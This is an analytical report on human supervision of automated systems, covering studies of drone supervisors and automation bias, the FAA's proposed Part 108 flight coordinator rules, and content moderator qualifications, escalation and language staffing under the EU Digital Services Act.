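The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but this is not strong evidence that they were equally accurate. With 15 people in a group, a simple test would fail more than half the time to detect a real difference as large as the one between the professionals and the last group. Professionals beat gamers by 0.9 decisions, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so the data are consistent with either a modest advantage for professionals or no advantage.

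The last column is the main basis for the researchers' suggestion that gamers could make good drone supervisors. A reviewer whose confidence tracks their accuracy knows when to ask for help, and the gamers' confidence tracked their accuracy best when danger was high. But the differences between groups were again not significant, and each person's correlation came from only seven decisions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Video Gamers Make Better Drone Pilots?* reports that the gamers had flight simulation experience. They were also much younger than the professionals, with an average age of 22 compared with 46.

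Professionals and gamers were significantly more confident than people with neither background. A manager who hired the most confident candidates would pick the professionals. They were also the most accurate group, but when danger was high, their confidence barely indicated which of their answers were right.

Wheatcroft and colleagues also report that participants were more confident when they left a decision to the automation than when they intervened, and see this as some support for automation bias. The published figures do not support the reported difference in confidence because they are totals, which rise with the number of decisions, rather than averages. The totals are about 38 points for automated decisions and 16 for manual ones, and at each level of danger the two add up almost exactly to the score for all seven decisions. The professionals averaged 43.6 points on low-danger automated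 decisions, which is possible only with more than four such decisions.

If five decisions were automated and two manual, average confidence per decision was 7.8 for automated and 8.6 for manual at low danger, and 7.5 and 7.4 at high danger. The apparent preference for automation would then come from counting more automated decisions. The earlier studies the researchers cite also leave it unclear whether expertise protects against automation bias. In one, pilots relied on automation more than novices did, but in another, people with more expertise relied on it less.

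Because the video stopped at every event, the design also did not test whether participants would notice that something was wrong, which is a major part of a reviewer's job. The accuracy score combines failures to intervene with unnecessary interventions, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a wrong-override rate.

### How automated landing changes the job

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether participants had to land the aircraft by hand. Schreiber's participants and the trainees at Creech did, which required quick, precise corrections from a narrow camera view, sometimes with a delay. Wheatcroft's participants chose from a list while the flight was paused. Flying experience would probably help more with landing by hand.

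The Global Hawk takes off and lands automatically, so the success of the Air Force's enlisted pilots on it shows little about how well they would have landed a Predator. In 2012 the Predator's manufacturer demonstrated automatic take-off and landing on a later model, the Predator B, and said it would reduce landing incidents and training costs. Such a system removes much of the reason to hire people who can land by hand.

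Pagan and colleagues compared the attributes that Navy specialists had rated as important for drone operators and for pilots of crewed aircraft. Of the 42 that were important for drone operators, 38 were also important for pilots of crewed aircraft, including task prioritisation and decision making. Hand-eye coordination, depth perception and manual dexterity were important only for pilots of crewed aircraft. The ratings suggest that these pilots would bring most of what a drone operator needs, along with expensive skills the operator may not use. The overlap does not show that people need flight school to acquire the 38 shared attributes, since they include dependability and written comprehension.

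Supervisors of automated flight still have to take over when the automation fails, and they may be out of practice. In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (2012), a Colorado State University thesis, novices who trained with automated help on a Predator simulator did worse on a later landing test. An employer that wants the operator as a backup for automatic landing therefore needs to have them practise without it. If the operator can only abort or divert, practice in recognising when to do so is probably more valuable.

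Cockpit experience may also help crews work together. In *Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015) watched eight two-person student crews carry out a simulated port patrol with an emergency, such as an engine failure. Experience in crewed aircraft correlated with better crew coordination, which pilots learn in flight training (r = 0.56). Experience with first-person shooter games correlated with better spatial orientation (r = 0.50). Extra hours of unsupervised simulator practice correlated with worse task management (r = −0.51), possibly because nobody corrected the students' mistakes. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, because the study examined many of them in only 16 people.

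### Did trained pilots have more mishaps?

Pagan and colleagues write that drones flown by trained pilots, such as the Predator, had significantly more mishaps involving human factors than drones flown by enlisted personnel, such as the Shadow. They suggest that cockpit habits may be a cause, because pilots learn to rely on motion and sound that a ground station does not provide. The claim comes from an accident review by Kevin Williams (2004), and people could easily take it as evidence for using enlisted operators in the dispute over rank.

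But the Predator and the Shadow differ in much more than their crews. Predator pilots landed by hand, while the Shadow normally lands under automatic guidance, so its operators have far fewer chances to make a landing error. Enlisted personnel landed the Hunter and the Pioneer by hand while standing outside, and they made landing errors too. According to McCarley and Wickens, take-off and landing errors made up 67% of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and 78% of the Pioneer's, higher proportions than for other drones. One reason is that the joystick's effect reverses when the aircraft flies towards the operator, so pushing right sends it to the operator's left.

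The causes of the mishaps also point to the equipment. Predator mishaps involved instrumentation and poor sensory feedback, which are largely faults of the ground station, and channelised attention, which means fixing on one thing and missing others. Shadow mishaps involved written procedures, crew coordination, overconfidence and training, so the record of the enlisted crews does little to support training operators less.

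Missions differed as well. A Predator can stay up for more than 24 hours, so crews must hand over control in flight. Several military drones have crashed during handovers, usually because the crew taking control had not set up its station correctly. A short flight with one crew avoids this risk.

The share of accidents attributed to human error can also mislead. Suppose two drones each have ten accidents caused by human error in 100,000 flight hours. If one also has five mechanical failures and the other has 40, human error accounts for 67% of the first drone's accidents and 20% of the second's, though it caused accidents at the same rate in both. Error rates per flight hour or per landing would be more informative. The Army has also used its own categories for the causes of accidents, which makes its records harder to compare with the Air Force's.

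Aviation Today describes an Air Force mishap study in which experienced military pilots made as many judgement errors as enlisted operators with no flight training. This finding is more interesting because many people expect cockpit experience to improve judgement, but it has the same weakness if the two groups flew different aircraft. *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors* (Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues, 2010) lists poor coordination, channelised attention, poor prioritisation and choosing the wrong course of action as recurring errors. Nearly all Predator pilots at that time had trained on crewed aircraft, so that training clearly did not eliminate such errors, though it is unknown whether crews without it would have made more.

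### Emergencies, force and long careers

None of the simulator studies tested judgement about the use of force. Participants landed aircraft, tracked targets or supervised cargo, and none had to decide whether to object to a strike. Cuevas and colleagues included emergencies, but their students knew they were in a short exercise, and the 33-minute video paused at each problem. It therefore could not show who would notice an engine failure in the tenth hour of a quiet shift. It is also unclear whether pilots stay as cautious when a crash can no longer hurt them, which McCarley and Wickens listed as a question for future research.

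Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 88 works for the Federal Aviation Administration in *Annotated Bibliography (1990 – 2019)* and found limited and conflicting evidence on whether drone pilots should need experience in crewed aircraft. They also describe one of the few studies to follow drone pilots over several years, in which Barron and colleagues (2016) examined three years of performance ratings. Some aptitudes, such as perceptual speed, were related to ratings in the first year. No aptitude measure predicted performance across all three years, but two personality traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism, did.

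## Supervising civilian drone fleets without a pilot certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed letting companies run drone fleets without a certificated pilot. Its draft rules, called Part 108, cover drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for work such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land. The drones would stay at or below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The FAA published the proposal, FAA (2025), on 7 August 2025 and received more than a million comments.

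The FAA has not yet issued the final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July, with a statutory deadline of 7 December. The FAA could therefore still change the staffing requirements, but when it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked only about right-of-way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other.

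### From the pilot to the company

Part 107, the existing rule for small commercial drones, makes a certificated remote pilot responsible for each flight. The pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. DRONELIFE points out that responsibility fell on the individual pilot even when the pilot worked for a company. A company-wide waiver had to be in one person's name, and that person took on the liability.

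Applicants for the Part 107 certificate take a knowledge test on regulations and basic aviation but no flying test, so the certificate is not evidence that its holder can fly well.

Under Part 108, the company would be responsible for safe operation and for making sure its staff were qualified. The FAA calls this a "corporate responsibility model", according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site that quotes the proposal. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk work or an operating certificate for larger or riskier work. Only certificate holders would need a formal training programme and a safety management system.

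The proposal creates two jobs. An operations supervisor has final authority over all the company's flights, and a flight coordinator watches the drones and intervenes if necessary.

| | Remote pilot (Part 107) | Flight coordinator (Part 108) | Operations supervisor (Part 108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Flies the drone and answers for the flight | Oversees flights and intervenes | Answers for the safety and security of all flights |
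| FAA certificate | Yes | No | No |
| How the person qualifies | Knowledge test | Company training, plus five hours on the same make and model in the past 12 months | Training, experience or expertise |
| Who judges competence | FAA | Company | Company |
| Control of the drone | Can fly by hand | Simple commands | Does not control it directly |

Another coordinator, the operations supervisor or someone else the company chooses would oversee the coordinator's five hours. Neither job would require an FAA medical certificate, but both would require vetting by the Transportation Security Administration, which may include a fingerprint check for criminal records. The government would therefore screen coordinators for security risks but leave employers to judge their competence.

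The FAA would limit staff to a 14-hour duty day and a 50-hour week, with ten hours of rest before each shift and one day off a week. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, objected that a coordinator could spend the whole 14 hours supervising flights. By comparison, a pilot flying alone for a charter company may fly for eight hours. The National Business Aviation Association, some of whose members operate drones, wanted companies to set their own limits for the FAA to accept.

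### Simple commands and several drones at once

A coordinator would be "on the loop", supervising the drones rather than flying them manually. The FAA would ban joysticks, throttles and other manual flight controls, but coordinators could use buttons, knobs or a touchscreen to give simple commands, such as changing speed, altitude or heading. The British Army's Phoenix drone had similar controls.

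The proposal sets no general limit on the number of drones per coordinator. Each manufacturer would state a ratio in its operating instructions, and the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight") explains that the agency would judge, case by case, proposals to fly multiple drones. A company with a delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones, but that limit applies to the whole fleet, not to each coordinator. If the manufacturer's instructions did not call for a coordinator, and the FAA accepted this, a drone could fly with nobody watching it.

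The number of drones per coordinator may matter as much as the coordinator's training. Suppose each drone needs attention once every ten flight hours, for three minutes at a time. While a coordinator with five drones is dealing with one, there is about a 2% chance that another will need help. With 20 drones the chance is about 9%, and such overlaps would happen about twice in a ten-hour shift. These figures assume that problems are independent, but a thunderstorm or network failure could affect all 20 drones at once, and the coordinator would have to decide which to save first.

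Manufacturers have a commercial reason to claim a high ratio of drones to coordinators, because customers save money by needing fewer coordinators. If the FAA accepts a ratio that is too high, even an excellent coordinator can provide only nominal review.

### Why the FAA proposed no certificate

The FAA says that the pilot of a crewed aircraft keeps the flight safe from the flight deck. It argues that as drones become more autonomous, the pilot has less to do, and the industry relies on technology rather than human intervention for safety. It concludes that an airman certificate, its term for the licences of pilots and some other aviation workers, does not suit these more autonomous flights.

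The FAA would instead examine the drone's design more closely. Manufacturers would have to declare that a drone met accepted industry standards, give it backup power and propulsion, and test-fly it for 150 hours without a failure that led to unsafe conditions. In its comment, the business aviation association NBAA (2025) restates the argument that such requirements reduce the need to certify staff. It considers the proposed training reasonable for people with aviation tasks. Furchtgott-Roth defends the proposal's safety margins and redundancy more generally.

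The 150 hours of test flights are weak evidence of safety by themselves. A drone that had an unsafe failure once every 150 hours on average would have a 37% chance of passing. A fleet of 100 such drones in the air would have a failure about every 90 minutes. Backup systems and the other design standards should make the real rate much lower, but a large fleet will still have faults that did not appear in testing, and someone will have to deal with them.

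Making the company responsible has clearer advantages, because the company controls how many coordinators it employs, how tired they get and what training they receive. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry association AUVSI supports the two roles as providing clear lines of accountability. Holding the company responsible also avoids unfairly blaming a junior employee for missing a fault while watching too many screens.

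However, holding the company responsible leaves open who should check a coordinator's knowledge. The FAA would still require companies to train coordinators in many of the subjects on the Part 107 test, such as types of airspace and the effects of weather, so it agrees that they need this knowledge. It says it tests Part 107 pilots because many are hobbyists and individuals who are less likely to know the rules. Under Part 108, it would rely on the company to teach its coordinators.

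Critics doubt that all companies would do this well. DroneXL reports that Pilot Institute warned in its comment that some could create minimal training programmes that leave staff poorly educated. A joint industry paper hosted by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) proposes either a standard licence or a defined training standard. The second option seems a sensible compromise because it would keep companies responsible while preventing each from setting its own definition of "trained".

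The business aviation association was more concerned about managers. It thought they should have some relevant aviation experience, because they deal with control towers and run the training. It also complained that the training requirements were too broad, because as written they would apply to ground handlers and package loaders, who have little use for lessons on airspace.

### The comparison with aircraft dispatchers

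Airline dispatchers plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. They share responsibility for a flight with the pilot in command, as the FAA explains in a 2026 proposal on dispatching. The FAA requires them to hold a certificate even though they never touch the controls. According to Pilot Institute, they need 200 hours of training at FAA-approved facilities to get it.

The dispatcher's certificate is a strong objection to the idea that people who cannot fly an aircraft do not need a certificate, because it covers planning and judgement rather than handling skill. A flight coordinator also needs some planning and judgement. The FAA takes dispatchers' working conditions seriously too, and its 2026 proposal would ban dispatching outside designated centres except in emergencies.

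The comparison does not show that coordinators need 200 hours. A dispatcher's mistake can endanger hundreds of passengers on a long flight through bad weather, while a delivery drone may carry one parcel across a suburb. But the dispatcher works with a qualified captain who may catch the mistake, whereas the flight coordinator may be the only person paying attention to the drone.

Pilot Institute proposed that coordinators hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights, including a written exam, but it did not ask for 200 hours either. This fairly light requirement would catch coordinators who did not understand airspace. It would not show how quickly a coordinator noticed a problem or whether they could handle several at once. Pilot Institute sells training to drone pilots, so it would probably benefit from a new exam.

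A certificate could also make a coordinator more willing to object to unsafe flights. It belongs to the coordinator, who could take it to another company after refusing to continue the flights. Someone whose only qualification is an employer's internal approval has more to lose by falling out with that employer. But a certificate would not help much if every employer in the area wanted the same unsafe flights.

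### Five hours of supervised experience or 25

The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a group of 39 unions that represent pilots, air traffic controllers and other transport workers, called the five hours too few. In its comment, *FAA Must Prioritize Safety...* (2025), TTD pointed out that other commercial operations require at least 25 hours with a check pilot on revenue flights, which carry paying passengers or cargo. TTD also objected that coordinators could count training flights towards their five hours, because training never fully reproduces real work.

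The gap is much larger than five to one, because airline and charter pilots do their 25 hours after earning a pilot's licence. TTD wanted drone operators to have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. That would include a lot of practice flying by hand, which Part 108 coordinators could not use. The experiments on flight experience in the previous section also suggest that pilots have a smaller advantage when an autopilot does the flying.

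Even 25 hours of training might not teach a coordinator much about emergencies. Suppose a drone needs a person to rescue it once in 1,000 flight hours. A trainee watching one drone would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing this in five hours, and about a 2.5% chance in 25 hours. Nearly all trainees would finish either programme without seeing a drone need rescue, which could encourage automation bias.

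In training flights and simulators, an instructor can stage failures, so a trainee could deal with a lost signal, a closed landing site and two simultaneous alarms in one afternoon. Real flights are better for learning about radio traffic, customers and commercial pressure. The FAA could require both, and specify which failures each trainee must handle as well as the number of hours, because five hours of difficult cases would probably teach more than 25 uneventful hours.

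### The dispute over manual control

Industry groups and many drone operators object to losing manual control, according to a survey of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Drone U, a training company, argues in *Part 108* that removing human override creates "brittle failure points" and that people should keep the ability to override in degraded conditions. Pilot Institute gave the example of a drone that loses satellite navigation, which its coordinator would be unable to fly manually.

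Some of these operators already fly drones beyond their line of sight under Part 107 waivers. The proposal would end new waivers of this kind, and Pilot Institute warned that this would ground thousands of businesses. An alternative that DroneXL (2025) published would let a certificated Part 107 pilot add a rating for manual flights beyond line of sight, and another for large drones. Pilots of crewed aircraft similarly add ratings as they move to harder kinds of flying.

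There is a fairly good case for allowing companies to fly drones manually beyond the pilot's sight, since waiver holders already do it and can employ pilots who practise regularly. The case for giving the coordinator of an automated fleet a joystick for emergencies is weaker.

A coordinator who took manual control would face unusually bad conditions and might not have flown by hand for months. They could land badly for lack of practice, like the novices who learned on a Predator simulator with automated help. Flying one drone by hand would also leave nobody watching the others.

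Still, a total ban on manual control relies on the drone's automatic fallback working when its other systems have failed. A company could keep one practised pilot on each shift to take over a drone in trouble while the coordinator watched the rest of the fleet. This would cost less than making every coordinator a pilot. The arrangement would be worth allowing if manufacturers can show that manual control prevents more crashes than it causes.

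### Skills that matter when automation fails

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, crashed into the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. In its comment to the FAA, AOPA (2025) declined to speculate about the cause but said the repeated crash suggested a systemic problem. Whatever the cause, someone who learned of the first crash in time could have prevented the second by stopping flights on that route.

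This requires no flying skill, but the person has to notice that a drone is missing, suspect that the route is dangerous rather than assume a one-off fault, and act within minutes. They also need the authority to stop the other flights without first finding a manager. Under Part 108, the operations supervisor has final authority but doesn't have to be watching the drones, so companies would have to make clear that a coordinator can ground part of the fleet.

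Handling some failures requires knowledge of aviation. Part 108 drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Outside the busiest airspace, they would not need to be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States cannot carry the standard broadcasting equipment because they have no electrical system. Pilots of aircraft that do not broadcast would generally have to avoid the drones, except in certain places, such as near airports. But a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study cited by AOPA estimated that pilots' chance of spotting a small drone near an airport was far below 50% in every case modelled.

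A drone may not detect a low-flying aircraft, and the aircraft's pilot may not see the drone. A coordinator who knows that crop dusters are working nearby that morning could move the drones before a conflict arises. Studying for a pilot certificate would help a coordinator understand why aircraft are flying low there, but knowing the local farms and helicopter landing sites might help even more.

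Other failures require knowledge of the specific drone system. If a drone loses satellite navigation, the coordinator has to know whether it will hover, land or drift, and which commands still work. This may differ between drones that look almost the same, so it makes sense for the FAA to require experience on the same make and model. Earning a general pilot certificate would teach a coordinator little of this.

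A coordinator may also have to tell other people about the problem. TTD argued that remote operators still have some of a pilot's traditional duties, such as talking to air traffic control. It wanted coordinators to learn how to work with fire departments and the command system that US emergency services use. This training would be useful if a large drone came down on a road and the coordinator had to direct an ambulance, because understanding the drone's software would not help with that.

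The FAA is right that automated flight reduces the need for handling skill, but that doesn't justify dropping tests of everything else. An exam could cover airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The FAA or the manufacturer could also use a simulator to test how the coordinator responds to failures while supervising as many drones as they will at work. Without such tests, a company could meet the five-hour requirement without finding out whether its coordinators can handle failures.

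The FAA could not fully work out a coordinator's detection rate or wrong-override rate from the reports required under the proposed rules. According to the FAA, companies would report unplanned or precautionary landings, losses of control and malfunctions that send drones into unauthorised areas. These reports would count some accidents and near misses, but the FAA would also need to know which problems the coordinator caught, which they missed, and how often they diverted a drone that was flying safely.

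### Canada's pilot certificate

Canada's 2025 rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight still require pilots to be certified. They also require the organisation to hold an operator certificate, so a regulator can make a company responsible while still checking individual pilots itself.

The Canadian rules cover lower-risk flights, and many of the drones still have a pilot who can fly them by hand. The FAA, by contrast, is planning for large automated fleets in which one person may supervise many drones. Canada's approach therefore doesn't prove that every American coordinator needs a pilot certificate, but it weakens the claim that company responsibility is a reason to drop the requirement. If both countries recorded accidents and interventions per flight hour, researchers could compare similar drones on similar routes and see whether the certificate made a difference.

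## Content moderators: language, training and specialist escalation

No regulator licenses content moderators, so each social media company decides who is qualified to judge posts, as American drone companies would for their flight coordinators under Part 108. A moderator's knowledge is harder to certify than a pilot's because it includes slang, jokes and local politics as well as the company's rules. Companies often hire contractors for routine review and send difficult cases to employees with policy or regional expertise.

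### From automated flag to specialist

Moderation usually starts with software or a user's report. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three main kinds of software. Rate limits catch accounts that act too fast to be human, matching tools find copies of material Meta has already banned, and AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software may remove the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Meta orders the review queue by severity, how fast posts are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules.

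The first reviewer often works for an outside firm. *Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) notes that platform companies outsource large parts of moderation, and Meta says its partner companies help it cover more languages and time zones. These reviewers mostly apply the company's own rules rather than the law. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

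Training follows the same priorities. Meta tests its reviewers on how to apply its rules, and gives those who handle allegedly illegal content several weeks of separate training. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes classroom lessons followed by supervised work on live cases, with same-day coaching on each mistake. Such training teaches reviewers to apply the rules consistently, but probably not to understand a country's politics.

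X also describes how its staff escalate reports of illegal content:

| Step | Who handles it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Content reviewer or senior reviewer | Whether the post breaks X's rules and, if not, whether it is clearly illegal |
| Second or third opinion | Another reviewer | Whether a less obvious case is illegal |
| Specialist review | Policy or legal specialist with in-depth training, language expertise or both | Cases that need detailed investigation |
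| Legal advice | In-house lawyer | Cases the specialists cannot settle |

Most posts that Facebook removes never enter such a process, but this varies greatly with the type of post. Meta's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 give the share of removals that software made:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
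| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

People made most of the removals in the categories where context matters most. For example, "I'll kill you" may be a threat, a joke between friends or a line from a film. Recognizing nudity rarely depends on language, and Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material that requires no particular language.

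### The Pakistani parliament speech

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician speaking in parliament. The politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The politician compared the hangings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding. Facebook users shared the post about 20,000 times.

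The most detailed account is the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). The board is independent of Meta's management and issues binding decisions on individual posts. Between June and September 2023, Meta's software flagged the video in this case 45 times as a possible violation. Ordinary reviewers examined two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second found that the post broke the rule against violence and incitement.

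After the second decision, the post stayed up while it waited for further review, because the news outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives certain accounts this extra step. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided that the post broke no rule, and Meta referred the case to the board.

Repeated flags make this kind of protection important. Suppose each report of a harmless post goes to a different reviewer, each reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising that the post is harmless, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one reviewer calls the post a violation is 19% after two reviews and more than 99% after 45. If any single reviewer can remove a post, repeated flagging by software will eventually get it removed. An ordinary user without cross-check might well have had the video removed.

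On 4 April 2024 the board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up because Meta allows threats in posts that raise awareness, and a news outlet had shared this speech to report on it. The caption described the strong reaction in parliament without endorsing the speaker. The board also found that the speech contained no credible threat. The politician named no individual targets, counted himself among those who should be sacrificed and had no history of inciting violence. Experts told the board that Pakistani politicians commonly use provocative language to draw attention to an issue.

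These two reasons call for different qualifications. A reviewer who knew Meta's guidance for reviewers could have applied its exception for news, which was not yet in the public rules, after checking who had posted the video and reading the caption. To recognise the speech as political exaggeration, a reviewer had to understand Urdu and Pakistani politics. It is unclear which qualification the second reviewer lacked, so the case is only weak evidence for hiring more regional experts as first reviewers.

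The first reviewers' authority may also have been too narrow. Meta told the board that it is hard to separate credible threats from rhetoric when reviewing posts at scale, and that its internal experts made this judgment after escalation. Even a contractor who knew Pakistani politics well might have had to treat the call for hangings as a threat.

Some expertise can be written down. The board repeated its earlier advice that Meta should tell reviewers exactly which factors to consider when speech may be figurative. A checklist could include whether the speaker names a target or has incited violence before. It would not help a reviewer who missed the metaphor, but it would leave specialists free for harder cases.

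Specialists can't help if nobody has time to look at the case. In an earlier decision, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a report by a popular Urdu newspaper in India. The Board recommended that Meta measure how accurately reviewers apply the exception for news reporting, and that it increase capacity, in every language, for the system that selects likely wrongful removals for another review.

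### What the EU requires of moderation staff

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, mostly requires large platforms to disclose information about their moderators. Article 42 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that they must report the staff they dedicate to moderation for each official EU language, "the qualifications and linguistic expertise" of those staff, and the training and support they receive. They must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

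The duty to disclose does not set a minimum number of moderators, so a platform can meet it by reporting that it has no Estonian-speaking moderators. The approach relies on journalists, researchers and regulators to notice the gap and make it embarrassing or costly for the platform.

Article 20 goes further for complaints, requiring platforms to decide them under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automation. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified". A lawyer might qualify for a defamation complaint and a native speaker for one about a slur, while a platform might argue that anyone who has passed its own training qualifies for both. The word "supervision" also leaves it unclear how many complaints a person must read. A later section covers the general legal tests of human review.

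*Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) compares the DSA with other recent EU rules and finds that they effectively require a mix of automation and human oversight. Platforms must act quickly on a huge number of posts and consider context, and few could do both with people or software alone.

### How many moderators work in each language

Meta reported the following numbers of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. The overturn rate is the share of automated removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

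| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main EU country | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 27.1 million | 20.6% |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 7.8 million | 16.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 16.2% |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | Under 1 million | 6.4% |
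| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 3.4 million | 6.3% |

Poland had one reviewer for about 180,000 Facebook users and Portugal had one for about 3,600. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Meta says its Spanish and Portuguese teams provide global coverage, and many of these reviewers probably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America.

Ratios do not show whether a small team can cover every hour of the week. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Three Latvian reviewers are too few, so a false rumour about an attack that spreads in Riga at 3 a.m. may have to wait until a Latvian speaker starts work, or go to someone who reads it in translation.

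Translation is a poor substitute for moderators who know the original language. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, people read posts in either the original Mandarin or an English translation and judged whether they broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers who read the translations differed from native Mandarin speakers in how harmful they perceived the posts to be. A translation can keep the literal meaning of an insult but fail to convey how offensive it is.

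Social Media Today reported that Meta had about 5,900 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from about 7,700 in its March report, and that TikTok had 3,738. Both totals come from the companies' own reports.

TikTok's earlier moderator counts also showed gaps in language coverage. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024 TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU, of whom six covered Estonian and none covered Maltese or Irish. The eight who covered Croatian also had to review Serbian posts. TikTok said at the time that it covered at least one official language of every member state. This could be true without Maltese or Irish moderators, because English is also an official language in Malta and Ireland.

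X started with far fewer moderators for languages other than English. In October 2023 it reported 2,294 moderators for the EU, including 81 for German, 20 for Spanish and two for Italian, according to the Daily Dot. X later reported a total of 1,275, with 1,117 listed under English.

### Languages with no moderators

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of these figures. The researchers collected moderator counts from the DSA reports of YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They averaged each platform's counts over time and treated unlisted EU languages as having no moderators.

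YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly all official EU languages. X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps, particularly in southern, eastern and northern Europe. About 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language, compared with 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat. The languages without moderators on X accounted for an average of 31% of posts in the countries where they were official.

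A language with more posts needs more moderators, so Tonneau and colleagues also estimated the volume of content in each language. They used a dataset of 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They identified the languages with software and used native speakers' judgments to correct for its error rates.

On X, Italian and Bulgarian had similar numbers of moderators, although Italian had 78 times as many posts. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had 7% to 9% as many moderators per post as English. YouTube had more moderators per video for most EU languages than for English, but fewer for Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers suggest this reflects underinvestment in Latin American audiences.

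The comparison with English probably makes X look somewhat worse than it is. X lists every moderator under a primary language, so its English total may include people who review spam and nude images from around the world. Meta reports such reviewers separately. The volume of posts is also an imperfect measure of need, because a language with little content may have a lot of incitement during an ethnic conflict. Neither problem accounts for the languages with no moderators.

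### What a head count leaves out

In 2025 Denmark's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, part of the Agency for Palaces and Culture, compared content moderation at eight major platforms. It started from the reports that EU law requires and asked whether a human was in the loop. It described a lack of transparency about who moderates content and how. It also noted that moderators' qualifications and language expertise may affect how well a platform can moderate across Europe's languages and cultures.

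Even a complete head count would not measure moderators' detection rate or wrong-override rate. For example, 23 Danish reviewers could be former journalists or new recruits, and they could have ten minutes or ten seconds for each post. X reports that 422 of its moderators, about a third of those it counted, had been in their role for less than a year. Data on experience is useful, but moderators may also become more prone to automation bias over time.

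The overturn rates in Meta's report seem closer to a measure of quality, but Meta calls them only a "directionally approximate" indicator, since some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error. The rates bear little relation to staffing. Spanish, with more than 3,000 reviewers, had a rate of 20.6%, while Estonian, with three, had 6.4%. The rate depends on how accurate the software is, how many users complain and whether complaints are decided correctly. A reviewer who rejected every complaint would bring it close to zero.

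Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU challenged internally, according to the European Commission. Here too, users probably challenge the decisions they think are worst, so the error rate among all decisions is likely to be lower. Still, about 50 million reversals show that a second review is worthwhile. Independent dispute bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025 and sided against the company in 295 of them. Meta implemented the outcome in 32% of disputes.

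Accuracy figures can also mislead when violations are rare. If ten posts in 1,000 break the rules, software that flags nothing is 99% accurate but misses all ten. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to follow a standard EU template, which covered the second half of 2025. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its moderation of users' content but a recall (the share of violations caught) of 0.15%. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100% and a recall of 52%. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke theirs down by country.

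It is often unclear whether a person made a moderation decision. Platforms must send a record of each decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta described extensive automated moderation in its own reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual even though it had made them almost instantly. Outsiders could not rely on these labels to compare human and automated decisions.

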